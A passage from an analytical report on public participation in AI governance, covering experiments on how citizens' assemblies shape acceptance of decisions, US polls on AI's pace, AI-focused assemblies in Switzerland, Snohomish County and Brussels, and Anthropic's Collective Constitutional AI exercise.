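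The assembly changed the ratings of people with little trust in politicians, while those with high trust gave much the same ratings with or without it. This is encouraging for supporters of assemblies, who hope to reach the disaffected, and it may matter for AI in the United States, where trust in politicians is low.

When asked about what they had read, 22 percent of respondents could not correctly say whether an assembly had taken part, and 40 percent could not recall the final decision. The results were similar among those who remembered everything, and earlier Dutch experiments found effects of about the same size. But people who forget an assembly within minutes of reading about it would probably pay little attention to a real one in the news.

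### When a government ignores the advice

*Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) found that an assembly can also do harm. Its experiment, run in the summer of 2020, had 3,102 participants in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. Most read newspaper-style articles in which the Flemish government asked 50 randomly selected citizens how to spend an extra €10 million on transport. The citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither, depending on the article. Others read that the government had decided without asking citizens.

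Adopting both measures raised perceived fairness by 0.64 points and acceptance by 0.45 on seven-point scales, compared with deciding after internal discussion. Adopting neither lowered fairness by 0.64 and acceptance by 0.53. Trust in the government also fell by about a quarter of a point when it ignored the citizens, but general trust did not measurably rise when it followed them. A government may therefore do better not to consult citizens if it is unsure whether it will like their advice.

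Even adopting one of the two measures seemed to leave people slightly less satisfied than having no panel. The researchers had made no prediction about this effect, so the finding is tentative, but it matters because partial adoption is the usual outcome. Van Dijk and Lefevere cite an OECD review of 55 mini-publics in which about half had only some of their recommendations carried out. For the French climate convention, Germann and colleagues cite a count in which the government rejected 53 percent of the proposals and altered another 37 percent.

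The Irish experiment found no such backlash. One possible reason is that in the Belgian scenario, the government had set up the panel itself, so ignoring it could look like a broken promise. The Irish respondents also read about a single yes-or-no question, on which disagreement between an assembly and parliament may seem more normal. Both experiments found that an assembly helped most when the final decision matched its advice.

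The Belgian result suggests that if an AI company convened an assembly for publicity and then released a model against the members' advice, people might object more than if it had never consulted anyone. Both experiments concerned governments, however, and the public may expect less of a company.

### Whether members seem like ordinary people

Outsiders may also judge an assembly by who sits in it. In March 2019, researchers at Queen's University Belfast brought 49 residents of Northern Ireland together for a day to discuss whether it should stay in the United Kingdom or join a united Ireland. The researchers then described the event to 1,018 other residents in a survey. On a scale from 0 to 10, respondents rated the participants' similarity to themselves at 6.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for Northern Ireland's politicians.

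People who saw the participants as more like themselves were also more willing to accept the outcome. Each extra point of perceived similarity went with almost 0.6 points more acceptance on a scale from 0 to 10, even after allowing for the respondent's own view of the union with Britain. But nobody varied similarity at random, so the cause could run the other way. People who already liked the idea of citizens' assemblies may have found it easier to identify with the participants.

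Unionists and nationalists each thought it important to include the other side, but slightly more important to include their own. It is less clear which groups people would want included in an assembly on AI. A translator who has lost work to AI might want other translators included, while a parent might care more about including parents than about balancing optimists and pessimists.

The survey described the participants as broadly representative. Organizers of real mini-publics often say the same even though their participants match the population imperfectly, according to Germann's *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*. In a dispute over a valuable AI model, the losing side would surely publicize any mismatch. An experiment with a neutral description cannot show how many outsiders would still accept the result after hearing such criticism.

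### Advice or binding power

Neither the Irish nor the Belgian experiment included an assembly with the final say. Conjoint experiments have tested that feature, but they measure which assembly people prefer, not whether they would accept a decision that went against them.

Goldberg and Bächtiger (2022), in *Catching the ‘Deliberative Wave’?*, showed 2,039 people in Germany a short video about citizens' forums and some arguments about their design, then asked them to choose one forum from each of six pairs. Forums were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen if their decisions were binding rather than advisory. Whether the forum agreed with the respondent had a larger effect, at 6.5 points.

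*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal?* (Goldberg, Lindell and Bächtiger, 2024) reports a similar experiment with 6,057 people in the United States, Ireland and Finland. Participants were 4.1 percentage points less likely to choose a mini-public with binding power than one that advised elected officials. They chose mini-publics whose recommendations went to a referendum about as often as those that advised officials. The results differed little between the three countries, even though Finns trust their politicians far more than Americans do and the Irish have seen several prominent assemblies.

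Respondents in the three countries also favored several safeguards:

- They preferred a mini-public in which citizens deliberated with politicians, officials and interest groups to one of citizens alone, by 5.7 points.
- They preferred random selection to volunteers, and about 500 members to about 20.
- They preferred a clear majority of about 71 percent to a narrow one of about 52 percent.

These results show a consistent but mild preference for advisory over binding forums. Goldberg and Bächtiger conclude that most of their respondents disliked decisive roles for citizens' forums, but an average effect of 2.5 points cannot establish what most respondents thought. The later paper more cautiously states that its findings do not amount to a general rejection of binding power. It also cites research from Northern Ireland in which people considered randomly selected bodies as legitimate as elected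 ones.

People could be more cautious about citizens' forums on AI because the subject is technical. In the German experiment, respondents were more favorable to forums on foreign aid and climate change than to those on refugees, and least favorable to those on cryptocurrency. Goldberg and Bächtiger suggest that people may doubt whether ordinary citizens are qualified to discuss a highly technical subject. They might have the same doubt about an assembly that has to interpret a frontier model's safety tests.

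Opinions may change as people gain experience with mini-publics. About half of the American respondents had never heard of them, and only about 4 percent of respondents across all three countries said they had taken part in one. Goldberg and colleagues found that those who had taken part were more open to binding decisions. But people who agree to join a mini-public probably already liked the idea more than most, so the difference does not show that taking part changed their minds.

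### Who supports rule by lottery

In March 2020, Pilet, Bol and colleagues asked 14,043 people in 15 Western European countries whether it was a good idea to let randomly selected citizens make decisions instead of politicians (*Public support for deliberative citizens’ assemblies selected through sortition*, 2023). Support was highest among people with less education, little confidence in their own political competence and hostility toward elites.

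Distrust of politicians alone doesn't explain support for mini-publics. Goldberg and colleagues found that people with little trust in politicians rated mini-publics slightly lower than people with high trust did, and that confidence in fellow citizens mattered much more. People who distrust both groups have little reason to want either in charge. Goldberg and colleagues cite Bedock and Pilet's (2020) study of French attitudes, *Who Supports Citizens Selected by Lot to be the Main Policymakers?*, as evidence that people are more supportive if they expect other citizens to be capable.

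The French seem to trust their national citizens' conventions more than parliament. In a survey that Equality by Lot's *Courant* (2026) reported in June, 67 percent of respondents thought it good for citizens to take part in conventions and 50 percent trusted the conventions, while 21 percent trusted the National Assembly. But the conventions only gave advice, so people who trusted them had not necessarily agreed to let them make law.

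Support also depends on what people expect an assembly to decide. Pilet and colleagues showed a random subset of respondents how many of their compatriots supported three policies. A random group is likely to share the majority's view, so people who learned that most others agreed with them could expect an assembly to agree too. Support for assemblies changed with these expectations. Many people seem to make a rough forecast of whether an assembly will side with them, rather than defer to it blindly as Lafont fears they would have to. If the forecast is wrong, some of that support may disappear.

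### American opinion on the pace of AI

Many Americans would probably expect an assembly to slow AI down. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026, with margins of error between 2.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

| Pollster and dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Pace at which the use of AI is moving in the US | 59% too quickly, 33% about right, 6% too slowly |
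| CBS News/YouGov, September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | What US AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac University, September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Whether US AI companies should stop or slow the development of powerful systems "until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
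| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Pace at which AI technology is developing in the US | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly, 21% about right, 1% too slowly |

A majority in every poll thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to slow down or stop. Democrats were more worried than Republicans wherever pollsters published results by party. In the three polls that asked about AI's pace, most Republicans also said it was moving too fast, but in the CBS poll only 41 percent of them wanted companies to slow down or stop.

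Support for a full stop is much lower and depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the CBS poll, 12 percent chose it, against 30 percent in the Quinnipiac poll about a week later. News between the two polls may explain part of the gap, but the wording probably explains more. Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and offered a stop that would last only until someone could evaluate their safety, while CBS offered a stop with no stated purpose or end.

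*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports another September poll, in which Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. A new organization launched by Alex Bores sponsored the poll of 1,502 registered voters. Bores had been a leading target of the AI industry in an unsuccessful run for Congress, so the sponsor had an interest in the result. Few people would side with billionaires in any case, and "the public" could decide through Congress, a regulator, a referendum or a lottery. The same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about, so they may want public control without wanting to spend much time exercising it.

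### Why a poll cannot authorize a pause

Respondents answer a poll question in a few seconds, usually without studying the subject or hearing the other side. Someone who wants AI companies to slow down may not have considered whether Chinese developers would also slow down, or whether the slowdown should cover medical research. An ordinary poll doesn't measure whether she would hold the same view after a weekend of evidence and discussion.

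Poll respondents also do not authorize anything. They know they are giving an opinion, not voting, and no law ties their answers to a decision. The pollster also chooses the question, so a government that took instructions from the CBS and Quinnipiac polls would have found 55 percent support for slowing or stopping in one and 77 percent in the other. Neither result establishes what a pause would cover or what would end it. None of the five questions in Hendrix's collection mentions a citizens' assembly, so a respondent who chose "stop" has not agreed to obey one.

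The polls suggest that if an assembly approved a powerful new model, most of the public might be disappointed, including many people who had supported the assembly because they expected it to say no. If it blocked the model, fewer people would object, but they would include the developer, its investors and perhaps the president. The experiments tested whether ordinary citizens would accept an unwelcome decision about welfare or transport, but not whether a company would give up a product worth billions of dollars because a randomly selected group had voted against it.

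## Citizens' assemblies and juries on AI

Governments, universities and charities have asked randomly selected citizens about AI, mostly about how to use it and protect people from its misuse. Few of these organizers had any power over frontier models, and the citizens only gave advice. Their meetings still show how ordinary people handle the subject when they have days to think about it and can question experts.

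### Twenty proposals in French-speaking Switzerland

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, working out what society and politicians should do about AI. The university's AI center convened them with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz. The EPFL AI Center's final report, *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), describes the selection. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people invited, 734 filled in a questionnaire about AI and 177, or 2.5 percent, volunteered for all four days. The volunteers were better educated than the other respondents and less often firmly on the political right. A weighted draw reduced the share of graduates from 49 percent among the volunteers to 37.5 percent among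 the members.

The members largely set their own agenda. On the first day, they heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the AI center, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the association CH++, then sorted their concerns into eight groups. They cut these to five on the third day. On the fourth day, they wrote proposals, edited the wording together and settled disagreements by vote, though the report gives no vote counts.

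Their 20 proposals include:

- a federal office for AI and new technologies
- a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses
- a label for work made by humans, and a right for authors to refuse the use of their work by AI
- an independent body to audit whether AI users and providers follow ethical rules
- a task force against cybercrime

Many of the others only state an aim, so someone else has to make the hard choices. It is hard to object to "adapt and strengthen copyright protection" until a draft law specifies which uses it would forbid.

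EPFL convened the assembly and was the members' main source of information, and it stood to benefit from one of their proposals, which asked for long-term public funding of AI research and named EPFL among the possible recipients. Still, in an exit survey, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 on average. They may well have wanted to fund universities anyway, since 57 percent of the people who answered the questionnaire trusted universities to develop AI responsibly and only 10 percent trusted technology companies. If an AI company's assembly made a proposal that benefited the company, it would be harder to persuade outsiders that the company had not steered the members.

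### How Snohomish County should use AI

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, gave its assembly a narrower question and a clearer route into law. In 2025 the radio station KNKX and the broadcaster Cascade PBS reported, using public records, that local officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to answer residents' emails, write speeches and draft policy. The county council then passed a resolution supporting an assembly on how the county should use AI in its services. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the council also agreed beforehand to receive the proposals and respond to them. Civic Genius, part of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June 2026.

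The organizers mailed 15,000 letters to random addresses, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without a permanent address. Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public* reports that five foundations paid for the project and that each member received $500 for about 40 hours. Civic Genius selected 40 people, balanced by age, gender, race and geography, but 32 came on the first day and 29 finished. Losing more than a quarter of those selected may have upset the balance. Some accounts, such as New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, give the number of members as 40.

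The members heard from AI researchers, a law professor, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from any county employees. The county executive's office kept staff away "to protect the independence of the process," according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Several members objected that they could not question the people they were writing rules for. The precaution probably did more harm than good. Members saw a list of the AI tools the county already used, which surprised some of them, but they could not ask staff why the county had bought the tools or how often they failed. An assembly on a frontier model would find it harder to get testimony that is both informed and independent, because the best-informed witnesses may own shares in the developer.

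On the last day, the members voted anonymously on more than 50 recommendations, and 35 reached the required 80 percent. The report listed those with between 50 and 80 percent as having "broad support." The only unanimous recommendation was that the county use AI only where it is the best solution to the problem, so the county would have to justify each use. More than 95 percent of members wanted a county employee to check any algorithm's result that harmed a resident, the resident to have a chance to appeal, and the county to tell residents immediately when they were dealing with an AI system. The members also recommended an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees.

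The closest vote was on a recommendation that the county use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or class of job. It won 79 percent, just short of the 80 percent threshold. If all 29 members voted, it got 23 votes and failed by one, which shows that a single person can decide the result in a group this small, even with a threshold that high.

Members presented the report to the council on July 8. A few days later, Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* that the council had recognized the assembly's work, which did not amount to adopting its recommendations. Jared Mead, a councilmember who had co-sponsored the resolution, expected that the council would not be able to adopt everything, but said he would be disappointed if it filed the recommendations away (Sanford, 2026, *Citizens work together to come up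 with their county’s AI policies*).

### A jury on a system nobody had built

Citizens consulted before a large training run would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, and a citizens' jury in Brussels faced a similar task. In *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, Pop Stefanija and Heyman (2026) describe asking residents about a hypothetical AI system that would decide which households keep their electricity during a shortage. Over three eight-hour sessions, the jurors heard from a computer scientist and a legal scholar, ranked types of household and wrote short stories about life with the system.

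The jurors repeatedly asked what data the system would use and how it would make decisions. The researchers could not answer, because there was no dataset, no algorithm and no plan for using it. The jury therefore produced general principles instead of specific recommendations. It said, for example, that the system should meet everyone's basic needs and should not cut anyone off without checking their situation. Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit that the result resembled the abstract lists that experts usually write. Citizens consulted before a frontier training run would have slightly more information, because they could study the developer's previous model. But they could not examine the new model's added abilities, which would be the main reasons to build it or fear it.

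The researchers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether AI should do this job at all. One juror complained that there was "no debate about if AI is necessary." Pop Stefanija and Heyman restricted the discussion because their research project was about AI, but they warn that doing so can turn participation into a way to justify a decision already made. Facilitators in Snohomish set a milder limit, repeatedly steering members away from the environmental effects of data centers and back to what the county controls. A few members wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to include them as an appendix. Such a dispute was less likely in the Swiss assembly, where the members chose the issues.

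The organizers in Brussels also had trouble keeping jurors. They drew 20 from about 100 people recruited online and in the street. Fourteen came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the last. Nine people are too few to represent a city, though they can offer useful ideas about an electricity system.

### What conveners have asked about

These three bodies follow several earlier ones. In November 2023, the campaign group Connected by Data brought a People's Panel of 11 members of the public to events around the British government's AI Safety Summit. In early 2024, during Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, the Belgian government asked 60 randomly selected citizens for their views on AI. Pop Stefanija and Heyman list older juries on sharing medical data, biometrics, data governance and whether an AI system's accuracy matters more than how well its decisions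 can be explained. Kyi and colleagues mention a 2024 German mini-public on disinformation, whose members also worked with contributions from thousands of people online.

In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part in a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI law, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The organizers compared the participants with control groups. The law concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions, not generative AI such as chatbots. The lab has announced that it also runs forums on AI agents, in which companies including Microsoft participate.

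| Subject of the mandate | Mini-publics that governments, universities or charities convened |
|---|---|
| AI in public services and in decisions about people | Snohomish County (2026), the Brussels jury on electricity, the Stanford poll on Colorado's law (2025), an earlier jury on accuracy and explanation |
| Data and information | Earlier juries on medical data, biometrics and data governance, the German mini-public on disinformation (2024) |
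| General principles and national policy | French-speaking Switzerland (2025), the Belgian panel (2024), the British People's Panel (2023) |
| Whether to approve, delay or stop a frontier model | None found |

There is no known record of a government, university or charity asking a mini-public to approve, delay or stop a frontier model. This is partly because the conveners have limited powers. Snohomish County can decide which software its employees use, but it cannot stop Google from releasing a model. A university can ask citizens about anything but has no authority to carry out their decision. The governments that could legally block a release have had other advisers, and may have been reluctant to ask people who might give an awkward answer.

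The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* announced a report in 2026 that urged the British government to set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The report came from a one-day "stakeholder assembly" of 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civil society and the wider public, not from a citizens' assembly. Participants also wanted a law that would let private companies use Scottish health service data only if the public benefited. People who already work on a subject can give informed advice, but their views don't show what a cross-section of the public would conclude.

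An Irish parliamentary committee on AI has called for a citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics, one of 85 recommendations in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. Ireland has experience convening assemblies, and its parliament is used to responding to them. However, "policy and ethics" is a very broad mandate, and without a narrower question the members could easily produce another set of principles.

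### How members handled the technical evidence

Some of the Snohomish members worked with AI professionally, while others began without knowing what a large language model was. Al Hleileh, who runs the company Civic Marketplace and spoke to the members as an expert, was impressed by their questions. They asked what happens to their data when someone buys the company that holds it, and who is responsible when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit or a benefit. Mead said that the members "probably know more about AI than any of the county council members" who would vote on their proposals.

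Both men had reasons to be generous. Mead had championed the assembly, and Hleileh's company sponsored the article by Barrett and Greene that quotes them. Mead's standard of comparison was also low, since he told Sanford that most elected officials, himself included, had little idea how government was using AI. A better test would measure what members knew before and after the process, but neither the Swiss report nor the accounts of the Snohomish assembly give results from such a test.

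One group in Snohomish proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15 percent, while others thought 5 percent more appropriate. This was the closest any of these bodies came to a rule for shutting a system down. However, neither figure means much without specifying which errors count, since misjudging 5 percent of emergency calls could kill people, while misspelling 15 percent of names would be a nuisance. The members dealt with this better in another recommendation, that the county should classify systems by risk and decide how often to audit them accordingly.

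Their judgment also depended on how the organizers presented the technology. The county uses an AI tool that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers, and humans still answer the phone. Members worried that AI might replace the operators entirely. On the second weekend, the organizers had them act out a scene in which a caller reports a heart attack to an AI operator that doesn't understand the emergency. The exercise was meant to help members see other points of view, but a scene in which AI saved the caller might have left them with a different impression. In an assembly on a frontier model, the developer and its critics would surely both want to control how such exercises are written.

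Members were good at saying what they wanted from a system and who should answer for its mistakes. For a release decision, they might have to judge whether a model that rarely deceives its testers would behave as well outside the laboratory, or whether a safeguard that stopped most attempts to obtain dangerous information was strong enough. Experts disagree about such questions, and none of these mini-publics had to answer one. The results in Switzerland and Snohomish are therefore encouraging about mini-publics' ability to help set rules for using AI, but they provide little evidence about whether members could judge safety tests.

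There is some evidence of how members' opinions changed. On average, the Swiss members reported a more favorable view of AI at the end than at the start, and the shift was statistically significant. In Snohomish, Hillary Moralez, who called herself something of a Luddite, arrived hoping to "basically just stop everything" and came to see the value of AI for services such as translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer, moved the other way and began to give more weight to social effects.

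American polls suggest that the public would expect an assembly to slow AI down, but the Swiss result is a reason to doubt that it would. However, the Swiss members heard about AI mostly from a university center that develops it, and they discussed its everyday uses. An assembly that spent a weekend on engineered pandemics might become more alarmed. We cannot tell from the shift in opinion among 40 people at one event which way a different program would move them.

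### Little said about catastrophe

In the Swiss questionnaire, 63 percent of respondents were very or extremely concerned about AI systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable, compared with 59 percent who worried about job losses. Respondents could also name up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3 percent of all choices, almost the same as ethics and transparency at 21.8 percent. Only about a tenth of the people invited filled in the questionnaire, so these figures may overstate concern in the population, but the worry was common among the people from whom the organizers drew the assembly.

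None of the assembly's 20 proposals deals directly with losing control of AI. Several concern jobs and copyright, and two recommend more social activities or local events so that people keep meeting in person. The members came closest in the report's preamble, where they called AI a "good servant, bad master" and wanted to limit its ability to make decisions on its own. They also thought it might be developing too fast for politics to keep up.

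Catastrophic risk was outside the question put to members in Snohomish and Brussels, but the Swiss members chose their own issues, so their mandate does not explain its absence from their list. They may have judged it less urgent than jobs or cybercrime, or thought it beyond Switzerland's power to address. They may also have heard little about it, since the report's summaries of the expert sessions mention how AI works, the resources it needs, digital sovereignty and data security, but not catastrophic risk.

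*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, taken before and after they heard arguments about AI and human extinction. Researchers asked how large the risk was, how high a priority reducing it should be, and how confident people were in their answers. But the audience had chosen to attend, and listening to a talk is different from hearing several sides and debating them with strangers. Nobody yet knows what a random sample of citizens would say about catastrophic risk after proper study.

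### What governments do with the answers

Governments that consult the public about AI usually do so through open calls for comment, which anyone may answer. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) examines three of these calls. In 2024, the United States asked about powerful models whose weights are publicly available. That question was closer to a frontier decision than any the mini-publics considered, because publishing weights is irreversible. Australia asked about responsible AI in 2023, and Colombia asked about a plan for adopting AI ethically.

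Very few people answered the governments' calls for comment. Australia received 510 submissions, Colombia 73 and the United States 326, or about one for every million people. Individuals sent 74 percent of the American comments, while academics sent more than half of the Colombian ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that none of the governments had publicized its call widely. Officials gave little sign of responding to the comments, and no continuing exchange with the public developed.

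The study looked only at open calls, so it cannot show that governments would ignore a mini-public. Officials also have good reasons not to follow a few hundred people who chose to write in, many of them with a professional interest in the outcome. Random selection would weaken those reasons, since a government could no longer say it had heard only from enthusiasts and lobbyists, but it would not oblige anyone to reply. Snohomish's council had at least agreed to respond before it knew what the members would recommend. The Swiss members addressed many of their proposals to policymakers, but their report mentions no promise from any public authority to answer.

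## Public-input exercises run by AI companies

Unlike a county or a university, the companies that build frontier models can change how those models behave. Since 2022, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have asked members of the public how their products should behave, and Anthropic trained a model on the answers. But a company that runs such an exercise also owns the product, picks the question and decides afterwards how much of the answer to use.

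### Why Anthropic asked for a constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called *Constitutional AI*. The company writes a constitution, which is a list of principles. A grader model compares two possible answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better. Many of these choices are used to train a scoring model, and Claude learns to give answers that score well. Because the principles are in plain English, people with no technical training can read them, argue about them and propose others.

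In 2023 Claude's constitution had 58 principles, which Anthropic's employees had chosen, borrowing from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other sources. Anthropic explained in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023) that writing the principles down made a model's values easier to see, but also drew attention to the developer's large role in choosing them. The company wanted to know what people outside it would choose, and it partnered with the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that looks for ways to give the public influence over AI. CIP also hoped that communities around the world would use the technique to train models for their own needs.

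The result was, as far as the researchers knew, the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in enough detail to show which choices the public made and which the researchers made.

### Recruiting people who already followed AI

The team considered advertising on social media, asking its own contacts, or starting from groups such as Black in AI and Women in Machine Learning. It chose a sample of American adults. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited people to match the population in age, gender, income and geography, but its tools did not let the team balance the sample by race.

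Two screening questions then removed anyone who was not already following AI. Participants had to have discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and read a news article about it in the past four months. In pilots without the screen, confused participants had submitted off-topic or meaningless statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not bias the sample much, because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people had heard of ChatGPT without discussing it with friends or family, so the screen probably excluded many of the 58 percent as well as those who had not heard of it.

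Anthropic's 1,002 participants resembled the country in age and income but not in their interest in AI. They got a page of instructions and a list of frequently asked questions. The Snohomish assembly, by contrast, admitted beginners and gave them time to learn.

### From 1,127 statements to 275

Participants used a modified version of Polis, an open-source website on which people vote on each other's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and they had to cast 30 votes before adding statements of their own. They did not discuss anything with each other. In the instructions, the organizers promised them "a part in the decision-making processes at a leading AI lab" and said that the rules would be used to instruct a chatbot directly.

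The researchers supplied 21 examples to show what a suitable rule looked like. Seven came from ideas in Claude's existing constitution. Some were deliberately controversial, such as a rule that the AI should protect free speech even when the content might be harmful. The researchers doubt that their examples affected the outcome much, since only the earliest voters were likely to see many of them.

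The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each. (Anthropic and the paper both give an average of 34 votes per person, but that is what one gets by dividing the votes by the number of statements.)

CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, statements that a model could not carry out, and statements about the product's features rather than its values. This left 275 statements, less than a quarter of the total. Most participants voted on no more than about one in seven of these, so hardly anyone could have judged the whole list.

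Removing duplicates was probably uncontroversial, but the relevance rule limited what participants could ask for. CIP rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means to do so. It also rejected a proposal to keep AI away from people with criminal records, since the company, not the model, decides who may use the product. By the same test, "Anthropic should not release this model until outsiders have tested it" would have been off topic, because it concerns Anthropic's decisions rather than the chatbot's behavior.

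### How a statement passed

Polis groups people who vote alike. It uses a statistical technique, principal components analysis, to place each participant on a two-dimensional map, with similar voters close together, and then divides the map into clusters. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people.

Those groups add up to 1,094 people, 92 more than the study's 1,002 participants, probably because the group sizes come from the raw data. Anthropic notes that its picture of the two groups was made before the researchers removed invalid participants and comments, and that the final numbers differ slightly.

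The researchers ranked the statements by a measure called *group-aware consensus*. For each statement *s*, it multiplies the agreement rates in the two groups:

score(*s*) = P(agree | group A, *s*) × P(agree | group B, *s*)

Each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees with the statement. If there are more groups, the formula multiplies all their probabilities. The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any one group rejects the statement unanimously. In this exercise, scores ranged from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution.

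If 95 percent of the larger group and 40 percent of the smaller group agree with a statement, about 827 of the 1,094 people support it, a majority of 76 percent. But its score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so it fails by a wide margin. The table compares this case with three others.

| Agreement in the group of 708 | Agreement in the group of 386 | Agreement overall | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
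| 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | Fails |
| 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.72 | Just fails |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 | Passes |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Passes |

A statement with 90 percent support can fail while one with 86 percent passes, because the formula penalizes opposition concentrated in one group. This protects minorities from having the majority's values imposed on them. It also lets a tenth of the participants block a statement if they all belong to the smaller group.

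The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, then worked down the ranking of public statements until they had 95 ideas from the public. They matched the number because they had not changed the training method and feared it might fail on a list of very different length. The cut-off therefore depended on the length of the company's document, not on how much agreement a principle ought to have. The number of groups also affects which statements pass. If Polis had found three groups, a statement with 86 percent support in each would have scored only 0.64 and failed.

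The rule kept only ideas that almost nobody disliked. Participants had voted on whether AI should put the common good above individual rights, and on whether it should put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement got enough support from both groups, so the constitution took no position. A chatbot can manage without one, at least for a while, but a company must either release a model or not, even if people disagree. If 76 percent of participants wanted a release, split between the groups as in the first row of the table, and the rest opposed it, "release the model" would score 0.38 and "do not release the model" would score 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03. Both statements would fail, so whoever had set the default would decide the outcome.

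### What changed between the votes and the training

The researchers merged similar statements and reworded what remained as instructions to the grader model. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." This left 75 principles. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints these alongside the company's 58 and estimates that the two lists share about half their concepts. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. More than half of its principles encourage good behavior, while the company's list focuses more on what to avoid.

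The lists also differ on the dangers of AI itself. The last 15 of Anthropic's principles favor answers that suggest, for example, less risk to the human race, less desire for power or less interest in self-preservation. The public's list has only a few such principles, including one against responses likely to "control, rule, or lead humans." However, the researchers merged three statements against AI ruling people into that one principle, while Anthropic's list kept its repetitions. Anthropic was unsure whether it should have removed the public's duplicates, since keeping them might have represented majority opinion more faithfully.

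Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The first attempts were unusable, and one model answered "hey" by apologizing for its harmful previous responses. The training data had put so much weight on harmlessness that the models were no longer much help, so the team had to reduce that weight. Participants had no say in this adjustment, which may have affected the model's behavior more than many of the 75 principles did.

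### How the public's model behaved

The two models were about equally capable.

| Test | Model trained on the public's constitution | Model trained on Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions on many academic subjects | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6 ± 9 | 8 ± 9 |
| Harm, Elo points | 0 ± 9 | 22 ± 9 |

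The Elo points come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with an existing Claude model set at zero. A gap of 22 points means one model wins about 53 percent of the comparisons. Huang and colleagues call that gap only just significant, while Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. It is unclear which model did better, because the paper calls the measure "harmlessness" in the text and "harmfulness" in a table.

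The clearest difference was in social bias. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The public's model was less biased than Anthropic's on all nine of the test's dimensions, especially disability and physical appearance. It was also less biased than the existing Claude model on six. The emphasis on accessibility in the public's constitution may explain the result for disability. Anthropic described the overall difference as clear but small.

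The models also differed in tone. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other answered that it had no view. On political questions, however, the public's model declined to give an opinion more often than the other. This is probably why its answers to opinion surveys were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum.

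One of the public's principles favored the response that is "least scary." When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's principles refused to write one, while the other model began a story about a girl alone in a house at night. The people who voted for the principle may have been thinking of threats, not horror fiction. They could not see how a model would apply it because the researchers did not show them examples of a model's behavior, which Huang and colleagues suggest doing in future. The researchers also did not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution, so the differences between the models are consistent with the public's principles but do not prove that the model obeyed them.

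### The decisions Anthropic and its partner kept

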